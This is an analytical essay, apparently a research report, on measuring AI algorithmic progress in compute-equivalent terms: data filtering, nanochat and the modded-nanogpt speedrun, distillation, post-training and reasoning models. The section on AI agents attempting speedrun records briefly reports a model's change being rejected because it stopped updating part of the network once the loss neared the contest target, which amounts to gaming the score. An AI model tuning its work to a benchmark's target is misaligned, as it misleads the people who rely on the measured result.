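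Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a more general version of this problem to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Millidge said that AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark and still keep falling short in real use. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because models already generalize to some extent even from reinforcement learning.

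OLMES may also understate the value of data. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, an analysis from the Allen Institute for AI, looks at a billion-parameter model trained on two data mixes, one of them roughly DataComp-LM's. OLMES scores appeared to change much less between the mixes than scores on DataComp-LM's own core tests. If OLMES responds weakly to data but normally to compute, it understates the compute-equivalent gain from data. If it responds weakly to both, the estimated gain is about right but harder to distinguish from noise.

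Two entries in Patel and Han's grid gave anomalous results: the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, and the Pile, a 2020 dataset that combines web pages with scientific papers, legal documents and code. OLMES tests little of what a model can learn from such a mixture, and other benchmarks might rank the Pile differently. Neither entry directly affects a comparison between 2019 and 2025, but both show that a single recipe or dataset can represent its year poorly. This also applies to the 2019 and 2025 entries, on which the headline gains depend heavily.

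### Data and recipes in larger runs

Patel and Han suspect that their data gains would be smaller for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so low-quality text crowds out more useful text. A large model can absorb much more low-quality text without harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat it many times. This problem is worse for today's leading models because, Patel and Han say, developers train them on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data.

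Mohri and colleagues' experiments support this, since their larger models did better on an unfiltered pool than on any filtered part of it. But *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports the opposite result under different conditions. It compares training for up to ten epochs on a heavily filtered dataset with training for one epoch on the unfiltered source, which was ten times larger. With suitable changes to the training recipe, the filtered data gave better results across compute budgets spanning orders of magnitude.

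The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Ten passes is a moderate amount of repetition, while the strictest filter in Mohri and colleagues' study kept only about 2% of a fixed pool. Filtering probably helps until the developer has to repeat the remaining data too often, and the right recipe can allow more repetition. Patel and Han's additive model leaves out this kind of interaction between data and recipe. Their grid wouldn't have revealed it if the runs were short enough to need little repetition.

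*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* also found that choosing how many times to repeat each document can improve a dataset. This gives developers an option between keeping every document once and repeating only the best ones. The paper argues that filtering will remain an important area of research as models grow.

Newer datasets as a whole could become more valuable in larger runs, even if filtering becomes less so, because they contain far more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly above the largest budget in the experiment. At 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to train on OpenWebText about 20 times over. Patel and Han's small runs therefore hardly measure the benefit of having more text.

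Small runs also fail to show much of the benefit of model research. Patel and Han warn against concluding from the factor of 3.7 that model research mattered little, because they think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models, texts and clusters of chips grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow. Mixture-of-experts, sparse attention, FlashAttention and better placement of normalization remove or loosen these limits, which a model with 290 million parameters rarely reaches. Without this work, developers might not have been able to train on today's huge datasets.

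This makes it hard to apply the 3.24 ratio to leading models. The ratio compares two kinds of savings in runs that were already feasible in 2019, and doesn't cover runs that an old recipe couldn't complete.

The experiment is also a limited test of the argument that inspired it. That argument, built on Qwen3, depends largely on synthetic data and on questions and answers written by paid experts, while Patel and Han mostly tested better ways of extracting and selecting text from the existing web. They didn't investigate whether synthetic data can expand a dataset without making models worse. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because a developer can only improve a fixed supply of text so far. They say they have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail in this way.

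The kind of data work that Patel and Han did measure may be easy to speed up. They cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements to datasets came from training models on different versions of the data and keeping whichever worked best, a process AI systems could carry out themselves. Each trial can be small and need little compute, but the results of Mohri and colleagues suggest that a filter chosen this way could be wrong for a much larger run.

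## GPT-2 retrained for under $100: accounting for a fall in cost

In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced that nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models, could train a model matching OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google TPU v3 processors for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time. The nanochat run took three hours on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Karpathy described this as a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

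The comparison uses CORE, a combined score on 22 tests. Nanochat's model scored slightly higher than GPT-2. The $73 covers only the final run, not the experiments behind the recipe or the work of selecting the training text.

A run gets cheaper when it needs fewer operations, when chips perform more operations per dollar, or when better software uses more of the chips' capacity. Only a fall in the number of operations counts as a compute-equivalent gain, so the 600-fold fall in cost can't be compared directly with the gains in earlier sections.

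### Dividing up the 600

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) suggested that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, system optimizations by 2.5 and better data by 8. System optimizations, such as lower-precision arithmetic, make much the same calculation run faster on the same chips.

The 6 comes from Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. The other factors are guesses, as Byrnes says. The factor for data is large because GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's came from FineWeb-Edu, a selected collection of educational pages. CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, so educational text should help.

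On these numbers, a FLOP count would leave out the factor of 15 that came from hardware and system optimizations. The remaining factor of 40 is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, compared with 2.5 times a year when measured in dollars.

Published figures allow a rough check. The nanochat run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about half of what its chips could have done in three hours at full speed. GPT-2's total is uncertain because OpenAI didn't say how many passes it made through the training text. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens, which gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP. It also quotes an Epoch AI estimate based on 20 passes, or about 213 billion tokens, which gives 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

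| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens | GPT-2 trained on 213 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Busier chips | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Fewer operations | 40 | 21 | 44 |
| Total | 600 | 590 | 590 |

The last column is close to Byrnes's guess, but the check can't separate the effects of algorithms and data on the fall in operations. Patel and Han's grid experiment gave a factor of 12 for a similar change of dataset, at about a quarter of nanochat's compute. Gundlach thinks much of the apparent data gain came from using data better. If OpenAI had collected more text and gone through it once, it could have trained GPT-2 more efficiently even if the text was no better. Gundlach suspects that better text alone is worth a factor of 2 to 4.

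Gundlach also divided up the fall in cost for an earlier replication, which Karpathy trained for $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about 11 and fewer operations for about 3, leaving a factor of 2.25 for better use of the chips. But the hardware factor relies on a peak speed that NVIDIA quotes for networks in which half the weights are zero. Ordinary training can reach at most half that speed, so the hardware factor should be about 5.5 and the factor for better use about 4.5.

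Other totals for GPT-2 vary because they measure different things. METR (2026) cites an estimate by Whitfill that training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware, and one by Gundlach that it became about 75 times cheaper. Both found that FLOP efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Whitfill's figure includes the time saved by lower-precision arithmetic and FlashAttention. A later note by METR (2026) describes that figure, rounded to 700, as a fall in the compute required, which is correct only if compute is measured in chip-hours.

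### The modded-nanogpt speed records

Many of nanochat's recent improvements came from modded-nanogpt, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 chips. The fastest run to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text holds the record. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

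Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed. The following entries are from Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, a copy of the contest's documentation from February 2025.

| Record | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 |
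| 12 | FlexAttention, with much longer passages | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 18 | Tighter limit on the model's output scores | 3.57 | 3.40 | 1.05 |

A fit like Ho and colleagues' would combine the effects of all these changes into a single calendar-year effect. The log records a before-and-after measurement for each change, on the same hardware and text. It also shows that progress was uneven. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

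The PyTorch upgrade cut training time by 8% without changing the recipe, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1. Gundlach estimates that such non-FLOP improvements account for a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, partly because the first entry already ran on well-optimized software.

That total is surprisingly low, because three early records that came mostly from running the calculation more efficiently gave a combined speedup of 1.33. These were the PyTorch upgrade, a change that divided Muon's extra work among the chips, and a switch to lower-precision numbers. Either other changes used the chips less efficiently, or the FLOP estimates, which Gundlach had AI systems make from the logs, are somewhat off.

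By March 2026, contestants had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup over the first entry. METR sorted the 77 records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques gave 3.0, and techniques invented for the contest gave 1.6. Most of the speedup therefore came from adopting existing findings.

Later gains were smaller and took more work. After record 19, no single change saved more than 8%. METR estimates that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It based this estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's reading of the code. The whole contest took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 of labor. These rough figures leave out most of the research behind the borrowed ideas.

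### Order effects and tuning to the target

Muon's speedup of 1.26 applies to its first version and the training recipe it was added to. Record 4 improved the optimizer, and record 6 divided its extra work among the chips. Together with the record that introduced Muon, they give a speedup of 1.63. On a newer track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time, Wen, Dang and colleagues report 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,325 for a tuned Muon, a factor of 1.69. The AdamW figure comes from a single run, and Muon's gain is 1.1 to 1.4 in carefully tuned comparisons elsewhere.

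A component's value can turn negative as the rest of the recipe changes. When the AI company Prime Intellect had AI agents search for better optimizers, removing one component at a time and retuning some settings saved about 20 training steps, because some components had been slowing training. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) notes that the agents rarely tried removing anything on their own. A log that records only additions would still list those components with their original gains.

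The contest also uses one small model and one target. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in much larger models, especially tricks that impose extra structure on the network, such as the limit on output scores. To test this, Jordan scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233, while Karpathy's baseline cost $576. The recipe was therefore about 2.5 times cheaper than the baseline at this size, whereas in the contest it was at least 3.4 times faster. The two tests measure success differently, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much of the gain was lost in the larger model.

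Changes to nanochat have to work across models of different depths, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. This rule excludes some of the tuning that would help in a contest with a single model size. Apidog, a software company, lists a later nanochat record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

Contest rules also limit what the log can measure. When the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached 2.77 with a tokenizer that needed only about half the vocabulary, but the run didn't qualify because it changed the tokens. In February 2025, stricter timing rules made record 21 about 2% slower, a difference as large as many later improvements.

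### Records from AI agents

Agents have become much better at this kind of search. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 known improvements, and the best agent recovered less than half of the speedup. By April 2026, AI agents shared credit with a person for four official records. METR considers all four real improvements, but none deep. One of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

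In June 2026, an automated system from the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to about 77, which is nearly 35 times faster than the first entry. Wang (2026) reports a time of 77.34 seconds, and BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports 77.5.

METR ran six models on the contest, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each run. After repeated testing, Claude Opus 4.8's recipe was about 1.5% faster than the starting point and GPT-5.5's about 1% faster. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change saved time by no longer updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the contest's target, but a developer who wants the best possible model has no such target.

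Newer models did better on the track scored by number of steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut this to 2,726, a factor of 1.21, while the best human result was a claimed 2,600. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 made progress by testing pairs of changes that helped together even though each hurt on its own. Testing each change alone would have given both a negative value.

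### Amodei's four times a year

Large developers don't publish logs like this, so outsiders depend on what their staff say. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described progress as a stream of "compute multipliers". In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he says that every leading company regularly finds many of these, often about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and occasionally about 10x. He guessed that their combined effect was about 4x a year, which would take about eight multipliers of 1.2x.

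That guess is close to the estimates from Ho and colleagues (about 3 times a year) and *The Price of Progress* (3 times a year), but Byrnes argues that the three figures describe different things. Amodei's rate would give a factor of 16,000 over seven years. Even allowing for slower progress at first, Byrnes gets a factor of more than 3,000, which seems far too high. Byrnes estimates that all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and good settings for it, amount to a factor of less than 10.

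Byrnes suspects that the rest includes double counting. Suppose a company's training software keeps its chips busy 60% of the time. The company doubles its chips, and utilization drops to 40% because the larger cluster has to move more data between them. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. They could fairly call their work a 1.5x improvement, but the company's useful compute has only doubled from where it started. Anyone who multiplies the doubling in chips by 1.5 for software will wrongly get a threefold increase.

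If a new chip supports lower-precision arithmetic and engineers adapt the training software to use it, the saving can be counted twice, once as cheaper hardware and once as better algorithms.

In the first version of the essay, Byrnes credited system optimizations with up to a factor of 20. But published figures for utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, have barely changed. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019, Google's PaLM reached 46% in 2022, and Meta's Llama 4 reached 39% on 32,000 chips in 2025. The highest figure, 55%, is less than twice the lowest. A commenter on that version concluded that learning algorithms must have contributed more than Byrnes thought, and listed many techniques in recent models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested.

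Byrnes accepted the figures and revised the essay, raising the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 to 10. But steady utilization is consistent with double counting, since utilization would also hold steady if engineers kept recovering the efficiency that larger clusters lost. A company could record a multiplier of 1.5 after every expansion and still have the same utilization years later.

The commenter's other main example is weaker. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter attributed this to better algorithms, but Gopher's paper describes none that would obviously explain it. Byrnes points out that Gopher's training data contained far more books. The comparison is also weak evidence of progress over time, because the older model was the more efficient one.

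Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, is still unsure what Amodei meant. The passage suggests another reading. Amodei says that new hardware has the same effect as a new idea, gives the examples in dollars, and notes that an earlier estimate of 1.68 times a year left out "efficiency and hardware". If his figure of 4 times a year includes them, it is a fall in cost, comparable to nanochat's 2.5 times a year, and multiplying it by growth in effective hardware would be a mistake.

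### Compute hidden in a teacher model

According to *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025, among the models that offered the best value. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the paper's threefold yearly efficiency gain. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them improve too, and reach scores that once required a larger, more expensive model. The paper mentions distillation only as one possible reason prices fell faster for better models, and nobody has measured how much of the gain it explains.

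As with DistilBERT, the size of the gain depends on how much of the larger model's compute one counts. Suppose an older model took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a developer matches it with a 17-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens that a larger teacher model generated. Training the small model takes about 10^23 FLOP, so the gain appears to be 10. But if the teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token, generating the text takes another 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the gain falls to 2. If the teacher itself took 10^25 FLOP to train and the developer had no other use for it, the gain is about 0.1.

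For a company that has already trained the teacher for other purposes, the relevant figure is 2. Users benefit either way, because the small model is cheaper to run. But if Byrnes is right, the yearly fall in the price of running models depends partly on training larger and larger teachers. A forecaster who multiplies the growth of those training runs by a threefold yearly efficiency gain would then count some of the same compute twice.

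## Post-training techniques: gains that more pretraining may not buy

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Post-training covers the ways developers then improve the model, such as training it further on worked examples, letting it practice on problems with checkable answers, or connecting it to a search engine. Davidson and colleagues also include methods that don't change its parameters, such as better prompts. Because these techniques improve different tasks and have no common score, they compared them using the compute-equivalent gain, which is measured in pretraining compute.

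They used published results and ran no new experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

### What a calculator and a verifier are worth

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Toolformer 1.5 × 10^22, so the gain on these tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The gain was about 7-fold on question answering, and there was none on translation, although Toolformer had a translation tool. The fine-tuning used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 0.1% of the pretraining compute, and the estimate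 counts no extra compute for running the model. The two models also had different training data, which may explain some of the difference.

To solve a math word problem with verification, a model writes 100 solutions and a fine-tuned copy of it, the verifier, picks the one most likely to be correct. With a verifier, a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter version with only ordinary fine-tuning. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, so the gain in effective compute is at least the ratio of their sizes, about 26. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution, for a total of 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the pretraining total.

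The small model with a verifier uses nearly eight times as much compute per question as the large model. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one, while the large model needs only 26 times as much as the small one. At 200 tokens per solution, the extra compute would cancel the saving in training compute after about 650 million questions, which is more than a researcher would ever ask but which a popular service might reach.

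### Why many estimates fall between 5 and 30

According to Epoch AI, the estimates for a single technique are usually between 5 and 30. The table gives some of them, along with running costs relative to the same model without the technique.

| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, share of pretraining | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
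| Verifier | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better selection of AlphaCode's programs | About 6 | 0.45% | Under 2 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

The range partly reflects which models were available for comparison. Including solved examples in the prompt also has a value of more than 26 on one benchmark, because the comparison again uses GPT-3 at about 6 and 175 billion parameters. The 9 for step-by-step reasoning is the ratio between the 540 billion and 62 billion parameter versions of PaLM. A true gain of 100 would also have been reported as "over 9", since there was no larger PaLM.

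Other choices push the estimates up. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest value they could find on each benchmark. The largest PaLM was also trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful. When they repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with other models, which were probably better trained for their size, their estimates were only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

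### InstructGPT and the preferences of raters

The largest values come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. First, contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative responses, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

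Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The models had the same architecture and the same amount of pretraining data, so the gain is at least a factor of 130, for about 0.3% more training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated a total gain of more than 3,900 by multiplying a gain of 30 from the written responses by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning. That total corresponds to an ordinary GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, which nobody had trained, and assumes that the factor of 30 would still hold at that size.

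Taken literally, 3,900 means that raters would like an ordinary GPT-3 as much as InstructGPT if GPT-3 had 3,900 times more pretraining compute. There is little reason to expect that, because pretraining teaches a model to continue a web page, where a question may be followed by another question. A larger model continues the page better but doesn't necessarily answer the question. The number is therefore large partly because extra pretraining helps so little with this task. The reinforcement learning also optimized for the same rater preferences that the estimate uses to measure improvement, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge makes the estimate too optimistic.

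On many standard language benchmarks, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3, so the gain was about 1. The exceptions were one test of truthfulness and two of summarization, where the gain was again above 130. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered scores on two reading comprehension tests, one common-sense test, and one test of translation from French, so the gain there was below 1. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage removed much of this drop.

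### Reasoning models: better training or longer thinking

Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much compute this change is worth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. By this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Across several models and tests, the multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

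The factor of 10 combines the effect of training with the effect of longer thinking at run time. To separate them, Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. Because users can turn the newer model's extended thinking on or off, its gain over the older model with thinking off measures the effect of training, and the further gain with thinking on measures the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would be a factor of roughly 3 from each.

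That split probably overstates the contribution of training, because Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking off. When a later analysis of the same data compared the models at equal output length, training accounted for only 6 of the 34 percentage points gained on a mathematics test, 9 of 24 on GPQA Diamond, and 4 of 49 on a set of competition problems.

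But this second split may give training too little credit, since the model had to learn to use a long chain of reasoning. If the older model would have gained nothing from writing more, the Shapley rule would assign 20 of the 34 points on the mathematics test to training and 14 to longer thinking. A developer also pays for the training only once, while longer thinking multiplies the number of tokens in each answer by 10 to 20.

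Epoch AI points out that the curve behind the factor of 10 ignores improvements in pretraining. Later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the value of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, and it hardly helped models write fiction or guess where a photograph was taken.

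### Faster learning and higher ceilings

A change to reinforcement learning can make a model learn faster, or it can raise the score that the model eventually reaches. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to separate these effects. They fitted this curve to a model's success rate on held-out mathematics problems:

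R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve applies to one model and one set of training problems.

A change that affects only B or C_mid has a finite compute-equivalent gain, measured here in reinforcement-learning compute. If a change raises the ceiling, A, the gain is unbounded for any score above the old ceiling. For example, using more precise numbers in the network's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

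Larger batches slow learning but raise the ceiling. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raises the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 and C_mid from about 2,500 to about 10,900 GPU-hours. The table uses these fits and an assumed starting success rate of 0.3, though 0.2 or 0.4 would give almost the same gains.

| Target success rate | GPU-hours, batch of 768 | GPU-hours, batch of 2,048 | Gain from the larger batch |
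|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 15,000 | 33,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.609 | 50,000 | 39,000 | 1.3 |
| 0.620 | Out of reach | 49,000 | Unbounded |

The larger batch looks harmful at one target and infinitely valuable at another only two percentage points higher. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so the smaller batch may be able to reach 0.620 after all.

Whether a change raises the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reverted them one at a time. All the versions, including the one without the more precise final layer, had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they learned. The precise layer still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists better data, more reliable checking of answers and longer contexts as changes that can raise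 a ceiling, and numerical precision as one that mainly affects efficiency. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 with the more precise layer doesn't fit that list, so it is safer to classify a change within a particular recipe than in general.

Short runs often can't distinguish the two effects. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the curve usually levels off only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Both fits predicted mathematics scores reliably at up to twice the compute they were fitted on, but were less accurate for coding and planning.

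### How pretraining changes the gain

The value of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where they could vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning with little compute. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

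More pretraining and more reinforcement learning are therefore partly complements, but expressing a gain as equivalent compute assumes that one can substitute for the other. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts that this share first rises and then falls, and that pretraining always gets the most compute. The chess experiments may have covered only budgets at which the share was still rising.

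The choice of score matters here too. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the chess models' chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. But for the larger models, it barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining was often the better use of compute for the second score. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models choose more reliably among moves they already considered. But on hard puzzles, Shen and colleagues also found correct moves that had been nearly absent before reinforcement learning.

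### When the gain is unbounded or undefined

Some post-training techniques let a model do things it couldn't do before. One group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it synthesize chemicals. A model that only produces text can't do this at any size, so Davidson and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain for such systems. They suggest instead comparing one agent design with another, which means choosing a reference recipe that can do the task.

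In other cases, the formula gives a number that no developer could test. There isn't enough text to pretrain a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest models used, and synthetic text would probably change the scaling curve. Epoch AI therefore says the compute implied by a very large gain may be "a purely fictional hypothetical".

The calculation also needs scores that rise steadily with pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the scores of pretrained models often don't, at least across different model families. The best scores of post-trained models rose much more consistently. A curve for post-trained models would therefore be a better reference for valuing a new technique, though it would measure only the improvement over existing post-training.

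Even finite gains are hard to combine across benchmarks. Google's Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text. Using fitted lines, Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at 5 on a broad science test and 1,700 on a test of competition mathematics. Choosing each final answer by a vote among many of the model's answers raised the second figure to 1.2 million. They consider some of these values implausibly high. The geometric mean of 5 and 1,700 is 92, which doesn't match the gain on either test. Adding tests on which Minerva gained nothing would pull the mean toward 1, and a single test with an unbounded gain would make it infinite. Multiplying Minerva's training compute by its gain on one test gives its effective compute for that test only.

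## From a measured gain to the contribution of one finding

One can estimate how much a finding advanced AI capabilities by converting its compute-equivalent gain into the time ordinary progress would have taken to bring the same improvement. The conversion is a single division, but the result then needs corrections for how developers use the finding and how soon someone else would have made it.

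### Converting the gain into time

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows g^t-fold in t years. A finding with a gain of m multiplies it by m at once. Ordinary progress would do the same after t years, where g^t = m, so

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

If software progress makes training 3 times more efficient each year, a gain of 1.3 is worth ln(1.3)/ln(3) = 0.24 years, or 2.9 months, of software progress. But developers also train with more compute each year. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the same gain is worth only about five weeks of total progress.

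| Yearly software progress | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Value of a gain of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 3 | 2.9 months |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 5.1 weeks |
| 10 | None | 10 | 5.9 weeks |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 3.5 weeks |

Because the calculation uses the logarithm of the rate of software progress, the result changes less than proportionally with the rate. If software progress is 10 times a year instead of 3, a gain is worth about half as much time, rather than a third. Anson Ho gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year in Epoch AI's newsletter, and across that interval the value of this gain, at constant compute, still ranges from 3.5 weeks to 4.5 months.

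The 5-fold growth in compute is uncertain too. The 4.1-fold historical growth that Gundlach and colleagues use would make the gain worth 5.5 weeks instead of 5.1. In years when training compute hardly grows, the rows with constant compute are the better guide. A forum essay, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts total growth in effective compute at about 10-fold a year. At that rate, the gain would be worth about six weeks.

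The rate can also change quickly. In the figures that Cotra and Denain analyze, a finding that lowered OpenAI's pretraining loss by 0.01 was worth about five and a half months of progress before early 2026 and about three weeks afterwards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from a METR investigation that Anthropic's overall progress is already at least twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling the speed of progress squares g, so every finding is worth half as much time.

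### A hypothetical finding, from five weeks to six days

Suppose a university group publishes a change to the attention layers and measures a gain of 1.3 in models with 300 million parameters. This finding and all the assumptions about it are hypothetical, and they show how the corrections work rather than what a typical finding is worth.

The gain may differ at frontier scale. If it falls to 1.2 there, a milder decline than Wen, Hall and colleagues found for Muon, the time value falls from 35 days to 25.

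Frontier recipes also contain other changes that provide part of the same benefit. If the new component improves the complete recipe by a factor of only 1.1, the value falls to 13 days. A careful ablation at frontier scale would measure both effects at once, but few researchers outside the largest companies can afford one.

A finding's contribution also depends on who adopts it. If developers responsible for half of frontier training compute use the finding, the average lead is half of 13 days, or about 6. This average can mislead, because the frontier itself moves by 13 days if the leading company adopts the finding, but doesn't move if only its rivals adopt it and catch up a little.

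| Correction | Assumption | Remaining gain | Lead at g = 15 | Lead at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Measured in small models | 1.3 | 35 days | 24 days |
| Frontier scale | Gain shrinks | 1.2 | 25 days | 17 days |
| Overlap | Other components do part of the job | 1.1 | 13 days | 9 days |
| Adoption | Half of frontier training | 1.05 on average | 6 days | 4 days |
| Rediscovery | Others find it six months later | 1.05, for six months only | 6 days, then none | 4 days, then none |

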